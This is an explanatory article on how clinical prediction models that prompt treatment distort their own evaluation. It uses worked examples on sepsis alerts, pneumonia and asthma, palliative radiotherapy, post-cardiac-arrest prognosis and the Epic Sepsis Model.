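# Evaluating clinical prediction models whose advice changes treatment

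## How a model's advice changes the data used to judge it

A clinical prediction model is an algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of some event from data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Many hospitals now run software that reads the electronic record and recalculates the risk through the day. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) use one such system, the Advanced Alert Monitor, as an example in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. Every hour, the system estimates the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. If the estimate passes 5%, it sends an alert, and staff may start a rescue treatment after a clinical review.

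Hospitals usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with what then happened. This works for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, but a hospital alert is meant to change what happens to the patient. If staff respond and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never occur, and those alerts look like false alarms in the records.

### From score to recorded outcome

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Suppose a hospital uses such a model, and it gives a high score to a woman with an infection on a general ward. The doctor on duty receives an alert and immediately gives her fluids and hydrocortisone, and her blood pressure holds. Her record now contains a high prediction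 and no event, but no one can tell from it whether the model was wrong and she was never in danger, or the treatment prevented the fall.

Epidemiologists draw situations like this as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Here one chain of arrows runs from the patient's recorded data to the score, the alert, the treatment and then the outcome. Another arrow runs directly from the patient's condition to the outcome, because sicker patients do worse whatever treatment they receive. The condition also has an arrow to the treatment, because clinicians may act on signs that the model never receives as inputs, such as grey skin or new confusion. When a factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, as the patient's condition does here, comparing treated with untreated patients mixes the factor's effect with the treatment's, a distortion called confounding.

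*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps from alert to treatment: whether the recommendation entered the clinician's thinking, what the clinician decided, and what treatment the patient received. Hospital records typically hold only the last. A doctor who never opened the alert may have treated a flagged patient anyway. If a flagged patient went untreated, the doctor may have disagreed with the model, or agreed but been unable to find a bed. The rate at which treatment matches the recommendation does not reliably show how often clinicians follow it. Suppose clinicians adopt the recommendation 70% of the time, the hospital carries out 90% of their decisions, and each failure gives the patient the opposite of what the clinician decided. Treatment then matches the recommendation in 66% of patients. That includes 3%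 of all patients, for whom the clinician rejected the advice but the hospital failed to carry out the rejection.

### Potential outcomes and a worked example

Statisticians describe the missing half of the woman's history with potential outcomes. Write Y(0) for what happens to a patient without the treatment that the alert is meant to prompt, and Y(1) for what happens with it, where 1 stands for the event and 0 for its absence. Each patient has both values, and the hospital sees one. If A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, the recorded outcome is

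Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0).

For the woman on the ward, Y(1) is 0, and her untreated outcome, Y(0), will remain unknown. The untreated risk is the probability that Y(0) equals 1 among patients with the same recorded data. Most alert models aim to predict this risk.

Suppose a hospital first runs the model silently on 1,000 patients, so the staff treating them don't see its scores, and nobody gets the treatment in question. The model flags 200 patients, of whom 80 deteriorate. Of the 800 others, 20 deteriorate. The hospital then shows staff the scores for another 1,000 patients who are just like the first. The model again flags 200. The staff treat 150 of them, chosen without regard to how sick they are, and the treatment halves their risk of deteriorating. Of those treated, 30 deteriorate instead of 60. Of the 50 left untreated, 20 deteriorate. The hospital therefore records 50 deteriorations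 among the flagged patients instead of 80.

| Measure | Meaning | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the event | 80 of 200 = 40% | 50 of 200 = 25% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the event whom the model flagged | 80 of 100 = 80% | 50 of 70 = 71.4% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the event whom the model left unflagged | 780 of 900 = 86.7% | 780 of 930 = 83.9% |
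| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 780 of 800 = 97.5% | 780 of 800 = 97.5% |

The first three measures got worse, although the model is the same and treatment prevented harm in 30 patients. Those 30 now count as false alarms, which lowers PPV and specificity. Sensitivity falls because treatment prevented events only in the flagged group, so the 20 events the model missed make up a larger share of the remaining events.

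The share of unflagged patients who stay well does not change, because the alert does not affect their care. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive this result in general, on the condition that the model affects care only through its alerts. The condition fails if clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance and treat fewer unflagged patients, in which case more of those patients will deteriorate.

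AUROC and calibration are also common measures in this field. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance. If patients are scored only as flagged or unflagged, the AUROC in the example drops from 0.83 to 0.78 in the live period. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. A well-calibrated model would give the 200 flagged patients an average risk of 40%, but only 25% of them deteriorate in the live period, so the model seems to overestimate risk.

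The effect can be far larger. Ansari and colleagues started from the data of a published deterioration model with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated clinicians responding to its alerts. Flagged patients who had gone untreated in the data now had some probability of receiving treatment, and the treatment had some probability of preventing the adverse event. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell to 0.24, even though the model's scores did not change. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that patients who had the event usually had lower scores than patients who did not. Nearly all the remaining events were in patients with low scores, because treatment had prevented the others.

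### Four questions about one model

People who ask whether a model works may have any of four things in mind, and the example gives each a different answer.

Evaluators may want to know how well the model predicts untreated risk. In the example, 40% of the patients it flags would deteriorate if untreated, both before and after the model goes live. Measuring this risk directly requires patients who went untreated for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as those a trial randomly assigned to no treatment. Running the model silently is enough only if nobody gives the treatment in the meantime. Ansari and colleagues discuss a remedy with the same limit, in which the hospital withholds the model's output for randomly chosen patients. This shows what happens to patients without the model, but these are not untreated outcomes if doctors already treat many of the patients on their own judgement.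 Ansari and colleagues also see an ethical difficulty, because withholding an alert may put a patient at risk once staff have come to rely on the alerts.

How well the model predicts outcomes under current care is a separate question, which can be answered directly from ordinary records. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses "current care" to mean whatever treatment policy was in force when the data were gathered. The answer is useful for planning care or preparing a family, but it holds only while care stays the same, and a live alert changes care. In the example, 25% is the correct figure for how many flagged patients deteriorate in a hospital that acts on its alerts, but it does not show whether the model estimated untreated risk accurately.

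A hospital most needs to know whether switching the model on helps patients. In the example it does, since events fall from 100 to 70 per 1,000 patients. The clearest evidence comes from a trial in which alerts are active for some patients and suppressed for others. Schuler and colleagues recommend this design. Balcarcel and colleagues favour randomising whole units or hospitals, but acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

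Accuracy is a weak substitute for such a trial. As Schuler and colleagues explain, the alerts can prevent at most as many events as there are flagged patients who would have the event untreated, 80 in the example. If the treatment lowers everybody's risk by the same proportion, then of two models that prompt it, the one with more of these correct flags will prevent more events. Without that assumption, ranking the models by correct flags can be misleading. For example, two models may each flag 100 of 200 patients who are going to deteriorate, and so have the same sensitivity, but one may flag patients who are beyond help and the other patients who would respond to treatment.

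The same model can bring different benefits in two hospitals, even if clinicians follow its advice equally often. Yang and colleagues imagine that each hospital has two groups of patients of equal size, and that the model recommends treatment for everyone. Treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in one group and does nothing in the other. In the first hospital, clinicians follow the advice for 90% of the patients who can benefit and 50% of those who cannot. In the second, these percentages are reversed. Clinicians follow the model 70% of the time in both hospitals, but the event rate is 4 percentage points lower in the first.

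Last, people may mean to ask whether the treatment works. In the example, it cuts recipients' risk from 40% to 20%, which a trial could establish by randomising treatment among flagged patients. Multiplying this 20-point reduction by the 150 patients treated in every 1,000 gives the answer to the previous question, 30 fewer events. If staff had treated only 75, the benefit would have been half as large, even with the same model and treatment. For the same reason, a hospital that sees no improvement after installing a model cannot conclude that the predictions are poor. Its clinicians may distrust the alerts or have nothing effective to offer flagged patients.

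### Care already in the records and care that the model prompts

Treatment can affect the data both before a model is built and after it goes into use. The best-known example of the first is a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. One method tested in the project produced simple rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

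Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and this care was effective. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a later talk on the case, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. If doctors had sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, the patients would have lost the treatment that made those scores low.

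The project's neural networks were the most accurate models available, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team rejected them because nobody could inspect them for other patterns like the asthma one. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see and change its weight on asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the data and found the same pattern. They suspected that the low risks it predicted for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain had a similar cause.

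A test of accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because Caruana and colleagues' 4,352 test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients and so had received the same kind of care. The low predicted risk for patients with asthma was a correct forecast of deaths under that care, and was dangerous only if used to decide whom to send home.

Widely used models share this weakness. British general practitioners use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and to help decide whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored that some people in their data began taking statins during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) use that term for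 treatment that begins between the prediction and the outcome.

Adding treatment to a model as another input does not ensure that the model estimates the treatment's effect correctly. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication as an input. Van Geloven and colleagues use it to predict the five-year risk of a hypothetical woman who smokes. Her predicted risk is 11% with medication and 8% without it, with all other inputs the same. The drug is very unlikely to be the cause of the difference. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model has no input for that history.

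When a live alert prompts effective treatment, its correct predictions may look wrong in the records, whereas the asthma model looked right but was wrong for its purpose. Retraining on live data can turn a correct model into one with the asthma model's problem. Suppose the hospital in the example sends an alert at a predicted risk of 30% and all flagged patients score 40%. Retraining on the live records would lower their scores to 25%, below the alert threshold. The alerts would stop, and the 30 deteriorations per 1,000 patients that treatment had prevented would occur again. A prediction can also bring about the event it predicts, as when doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model rates as hopeless, and the harmful model then appears accurate.

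Doctors noticed this problem long before hospitals had software of this kind. Van Geloven and colleagues trace it to a 1987 article by Jørgen Hilden and Dik Habbema, who wrote that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". Researchers in obstetrics discussed a "treatment paradox" in 2016. The phrase that caught on came from the title of a 2019 article by Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh, "Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…", in which they proposed including treatments in the model. In a reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agreed about the problem but argued that including treatments is not enough, for the kind of reason that PREDICT illustrates. They wrote that an alert model should target the patient's risk "if we do not intervene",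 and that estimating this risk requires methods designed for questions of cause and effect.

Computer scientists have described the problem more generally. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to cases where using a model changes the data it later receives. The main mathematical change is to measure a model's error on the distribution of data that results from deploying it, rather than on a fixed distribution. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and distinguishes shifts that a model causes from shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population. If accuracy falls after a hospital starts using an alert, the cause may be either kind of shift or both.

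### What it takes to recover the untreated outcome

Without a trial, researchers must use ordinary patient records to estimate what would have happened to treated patients if they had not been treated. Statistical formulas can correct much of the bias, but only under assumptions about how patients came to be treated.

The mildest of these assumptions is consistency, which means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the care they received. It can fail when "treated" covers more than one kind of care. If the same code in the record stands for fluids given immediately and fluids given five hours later, Y(1) has no single meaning, and neither does an estimate of the treatment's effect.

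No unmeasured confounding is the assumption that, among patients who are alike on the recorded variables, who gets treated is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without treatment. The example satisfied this assumption because staff chose whom to treat without regard to severity. The 50 flagged patients left untreated are therefore a fair sample of all 200, and their event rate of 40% is the correct PPV. Suppose instead that nurses pick out the sicker patients at the bedside, so that 70 of the 80 who would deteriorate without treatment are among the 150 treated. The untreated 50 then contain 10 events, and a researcher who drops the treated patients gets a PPV of 20%, half the true value. In simulations, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, found that leaving out treated patients gave correct results only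 when treatment was random.

If the reasons for treatment are in the record, researchers can use inverse probability weighting to estimate how many patients would have deteriorated untreated. For example, a model might flag 100 patients with low blood pressure, of whom 60 would deteriorate untreated, and 100 with normal pressure, of whom 20 would, for an overall rate of 40%. Staff treat 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Of the 10 untreated patients with low pressure, 6 deteriorate, and of the 40 with normal pressure, 8 do, so the raw rate is 28%. Patients with low pressure had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts as 10. Patients with normal pressure had a 40% chance, so each untreated patient counts as 2.5. The weighted events total 60 and 20, which brings the rate back to 40%. The method cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded,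 and no test on the data can rule such reasons out.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. If a protocol required treatment for everyone with low blood pressure, that group would have no untreated patients to count more heavily. Even without such a rule, the estimate can depend on a few people, as in the example above, where 6 events represent 60. Pajouheshnia and colleagues warn that guidelines which prescribe treatment above a certain risk can produce this situation, and an alert threshold is such a guideline. The more consistently staff act on the alerts, the fewer untreated flagged patients remain for estimating what the alerts prevented.

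Real data often do not meet these conditions. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), researchers considered using weighting to check a model that predicts risk under different treatments, but judged that their data supported neither overlap nor the absence of unmeasured confounding. They instead used a check that assumed their estimates of the treatment's effect were correct, and acknowledged that this was circular.

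## Radiotherapy for advanced cancer: a model that harms patients and still scores well

When clinicians use a prediction to decide who should go without treatment, a harmful model can look better after its launch than before. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people, and it decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest.

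Researchers then use the centre's past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, and in this example the centre has stopped treating the only patients whose lives radiotherapy prolonged.

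Suppose, for illustration, that the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow group survivors | Fast group survivors | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
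| Slow group only (the centre's choice) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Fast group only | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |

The model gives only two different scores, so its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours (58.3%) and 50 of the 80 dead had fast-growing ones (62.5%), which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, the shares are 70 of 100 survivors and 70 of 100 dead, which gives 0.70. The model now separates survivors from the dead better, even though 20 more patients have died.

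The centre should have chosen the policy in the last row. It would have spared 100 people the side effects without causing any deaths, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.60. A centre that compared the two policies by AUROC would pick the harmful one. The centre could not have foreseen the harm from its own records either. Everyone in them had received radiotherapy, so there was no overlap, and the data did not show how patients with fast-growing tumours would do without radiotherapy.

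### When the AUROC rises and when patients are harmed

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its treatment threshold, "self-fulfilling" if its AUROC after launch is at least as high as before. They call it "harmful" to a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. A self-fulfilling model can therefore be beneficial. Harm refers only to the outcome that the model predicts, so the definition doesn't count the side effects that untreated patients avoid.

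These results apply to a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, which splits patients into two groups whose proportions stay the same. Before the launch, clinicians treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so they treat one group and not the other. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one group, and only that group's outcomes can change. The AUROC rises if the change moves the two groups' outcomes further apart, and falls if it brings them closer together.

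Harm occurs if clinicians withdraw a treatment from a group that it helps, or start giving one to a group that it hurts. Whether the model is self-fulfilling depends on what it predicts. The AUROC cannot fall if treatment makes the predicted event more likely in both groups, and must fall if treatment makes it less likely in both. When the event is survival, a treatment that benefits everyone makes it more likely in both groups, so the centre's patients would have suffered in the same way if radiotherapy had also worked on slow-growing tumours. When the event is a heart attack, such a treatment makes it less likely in both groups, and the AUROC falls because the treatment works. The conditions for harm and for a rising AUROC do not depend on how accurate the model was before launch.

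Van Amsterdam and colleagues combine these results in a table that links a change in AUROC to its effect on patients:

| Whom clinicians treat after launch | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest predicted risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
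| Patients at the highest predicted risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row of the table, and a hospital that introduces a new treatment for patients flagged by an alert is in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital launched it without a proper evaluation. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

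To see whether it takes extreme conditions for a model to harm patients while its AUROC rises, they calculated outcomes before and after launch for a large grid of invented settings. The feature multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5, and the treatment multiplied them by between 0.4 and 2.5, with an effect that could differ between the groups. Their main analysis kept only settings where the treatment helped on average, since regulators rarely approve treatments that do not. Some models were still harmful and self-fulfilling, including some whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without a large difference in treatment effect between the groups.

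The theory gives no guarantee when treatment makes the event more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The appendix to van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint includes 764 such settings. The AUROC rose or stayed the same in 244 of them, once the table's two swapped column headings are corrected. These counts depend on the values chosen for the grid, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

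### Why unchanged calibration means unchanged outcomes

Unlike the AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, calibration depends on the predicted probabilities themselves. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for the fast group, but only 30% survive after the change, so a calibration check would show a gap of 20 percentage points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has changed nobody's chance of the outcome.

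The proof starts from a model that fits the old data exactly, so that each group's score equals its event rate before launch. In the example the scores are 0.70 and 0.50. Because the two groups have different scores, good calibration after launch requires each group's new event rate to equal its score as well. The old and new rates must then be the same. For a group with feature x, the difference between them is

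new rate − old rate = (new share treated − old share treated) × (P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)).

The second bracket is the effect of treatment in that group. The product is zero only if the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect in that group. For the fast group, the product is (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.20, which is the gap the calibration check would show.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. That is too strong if anything besides the predicted outcome matters, such as side effects. If the centre had stopped treating the slow group instead, the predictions of 70% and 50% would still have been exactly right, and 100 people would have avoided side effects, which was the aim.

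If the centre refits its model to the new records, the warning disappears. The fast group's score drops to 0.30, and the next check finds perfect calibration because the model has now been fitted to outcomes under the harmful policy. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of this cycle in intensive care. A hospital uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and excludes patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, does not receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% survival for similar patients. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital will not discover that it could now save them.

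Calibration before launch is even less informative about treatment. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome equals a patient characteristic x, plus the treatment's effect times the dose, plus random noise, and higher outcomes are better. Doses are measured relative to some standard, so they can be negative. If the effect is +1 and earlier patients received an average dose of 1, the expected outcome is x + 1. It is also x + 1 if the effect is −1 and the average dose was −1. The same model is therefore perfectly calibrated whether the treatment helps or harms. A decision-maker who wrongly assumes an average dose of −1 infers from a prediction that a helpful treatment is harmful, but reaches the correct conclusion once told the true average.

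### More than two groups, and mixed earlier care

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated features and earlier treatment policies to future work. Part of the calibration result still holds in these cases. If a model is calibrated both before and after launch, patients with a score of 0.40 have a 40% event rate in both periods, however many features the model uses and whomever doctors treated before launch. If the mix of scores is also unchanged, the total number of events stays the same.

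The claim about each kind of patient does not carry over. Suppose 200 patients have a score of 0.40, and the model prompts a treatment that lowers the risk to 20% in half of them and raises it to 60% in the other half. The event rate among the 200 is still 40%, so the model stays calibrated while helping 100 patients and harming 100. This cannot happen with only two groups and two scores. Calibration can also hide a benefit if treatment improves while patients become sicker in ways the model does not measure.

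The table is more fragile, because most hospitals already treat some patients before they adopt a model. Suppose the centre had been giving radiotherapy to half of each group, chosen at random, and that the fast group's survival is again 50% with treatment and 30% without. The model then directs all the treatment to the slow group, so the number of survivors in the fast group falls from 40 to 30. If radiotherapy raises the slow group's survival from 40% to 70%, total survivors increase from 95 to 100 and the AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.70. If it raises the slow group's survival only from 60% to 70%, total survivors fall from 105 to 100, but the AUROC still rises, from 0.63 to 0.70. The centre can therefore no longer tell from a rise in AUROC whether the model increased or reduced the number of survivors.

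With a third group, the table can be wrong even if the centre used to treat everyone. Suppose 10 patients have a predicted survival of 70%, 100 have 50% and 100 have 40%, and the centre now treats only the first 10. If survival without treatment is 10% in the middle group and 35% in the last, total survivors fall from 97 to 52. The AUROC also falls, from 0.57 to 0.41, because the middle group now does worse than the group ranked below it, so the table would class the change as a benefit. These numbers are extreme, but they show that the table's conclusions depend on there being only two groups.

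### Withdrawal of intensive care after a poor prognosis

Doctors already use some scores to limit treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid giving burdensome treatment to patients they do not expect to benefit. Wrong predictions have the most serious consequences in intensive care, where a model's forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support, as Fybish and Susnjak point out.

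*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on the ethics of such prognoses, describes Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to stop life support. According to the article, this decision can be highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out.

Decisions like this are common. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors stopped life support for most or nearly all patients with a poor neurological prognosis, and limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* reports 510 decisions to limit life support in patients resuscitated with a heart-lung machine, 300 of them based on a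 poor neurological outlook. Doctors made the decisions after a median of two days, and more often on the first day than on any other.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, estimated how many of these patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients who arrived comatose at one American centre between 2010 and 2022, 1,431 died and it was unclear whether they could have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after less intensive treatment. Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

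In 913 of the 1,431 cases (63.8%), at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. All the specialists did so in only 227 cases (15.9%), and they all put it at 10% or more in just 18. The median estimate was below 1%. The 63.8% figure thus reflects disagreement among specialists about small chances more than a consensus that patients could have been saved. The estimates may be biased, because the specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. But when they were shown 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without being told the outcome, no specialist put the chance at 25% or less. The timing of withdrawal is also a concern, because half the withdrawals for neurological reasons took place within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke up took longer than 91 hours to do so.

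*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports more reassuring results from another hospital. Some patients there stayed on life support despite poor test results, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery. These patients' outcomes did not depend on withdrawal, so they provide direct evidence about predictions that doctors did not act on. But the hospital combined several tests and in most cases waited at least seven days, so its results provide little evidence about decisions made on the second day.

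These studies all concern doctors' own judgement, but a model can learn that judgement from the records. If researchers label everyone who died after withdrawal as a patient who could not have recovered, the model partly learns when doctors give up. Leaving these patients out creates a different problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this with patients from the same registry in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. They trained one neural network on only the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, and another that was also trained to match the specialists' estimates for the 1,429 uncertain ones. On the patients with known outcomes, the two networks had almost identical AUROCs, at 0.882 and 0.884. For the uncertain patients, the first network's predictions differed from the specialists' estimates by 41 percentage points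 on average, and the second's by 5.

The second network came close to the specialists partly by predicting low chances for nearly everyone, including patients who recovered, and its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were much less accurate. It is therefore not simply the better model, and the specialists' estimates are not the truth either. Still, two models with the same AUROC would give a family very different predictions, and the AUROC gives no reason to prefer either.

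There is much less evidence that a model's output changes such decisions. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, showed 51 American oncologists three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a survival estimate from a supposed algorithm. The share of accurate prognoses rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had built the algorithm's estimates around the correct answers. Recommendations for palliative care changed by only 0.7 points, and recommendations for discussing future care by 1.3. Doctors may react differently to real patients, and the study did not ask about withdrawing life support. Even so, it shows that doctors can accept a prediction without acting on it, in which case the prediction cannot be self-fulfilling.

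Software for these decisions exists. *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners* describes the IMPACT calculator, which predicts outcomes after brain injury from early data, and lists counselling families and allocating resources among the uses of such predictions. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* presents a tool for deciding whether to continue or withdraw life support. Its developers asked 36 intensive care doctors what they would do in 25 hypothetical cases and fitted a model to their answers. The tool shows a doctor what colleagues would probably do, so it can make decisions more uniform even without evidence on which patients would have survived.

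### Models that are broken for other reasons

Accuracy checks are still useful. A model can fail because its developers trained it on unrepresentative patients or because another hospital records its data differently, and a check can expose this before anyone acts on the scores. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example with five models for chronic kidney disease. All five had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on test data from the same source as their training data. On 100 patients from a different database, their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. Those patients came from a small sample released for software development, so the figures do not estimate how the models would perform in a hospital. But no doctor had seen the models' scores, so the scores could not have caused the failure by changing treatment.

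This kind of check before launch can stop a broken model from reaching patients, but it would not have stopped the radiotherapy model, which correctly predicted who would live longest under the centre's existing care. A more accurate model that ranked the patients in the same order would have led the centre to the same decision.

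## The Epic Sepsis Model: when clinicians' actions enter both the prediction and the outcome

Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, is harder to identify from records than the deaths at the radiotherapy centre. Its early symptoms are vague, specialists disagree about its definition, and researchers usually identify cases afterwards, partly from the tests and drugs that clinicians ordered. An alert that prompts clinicians to order these can therefore change whether a patient counts as having had sepsis without changing the patient's illness.

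The most widely used sepsis alerts in the United States come from Epic Systems, whose electronic record software serves 54% of the country's patients, according to its chief executive. In 2018 Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression that combines weighted inputs into a score between 0 and 100, recalculated every 20 minutes. Each hospital picks its own alert threshold. Epic suggests a score between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

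Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:20 the score rises, partly because of the order, and triggers an alert. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The records show a correct prediction 40 minutes in advance, but the doctor learned nothing new from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs include information that depends on the outcome or on someone having already recognised it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likens it to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial.

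Clinicians' actions also shaped what Epic trained version 1 to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the model's independent evaluators, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

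Singh and colleagues published the first prominent independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in 2021. In 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Later studies found similar results elsewhere. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across single hospitals.

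### Three cut-off times at Michigan

The 2021 study used only the scores from before each patient met the criteria for sepsis, but many doctors had already begun to act by the time their patients met them. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from the period after doctors had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Because an alert goes out the first time the score crosses the threshold, they gave each hospitalisation the highest score it reached before a cut-off time, and then varied that time.

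| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Scores counted up to discharge include those from after the diagnosis, when the record is full of abnormal results and treatments. Kamran and colleagues treated the resulting figure as an upper limit and considered the predictions behind it clinically meaningless. The usual method is to count scores only until the patient meets the sepsis criteria. The third method stops at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can show that tissues are short of oxygen), if that order came before the patient met the criteria.

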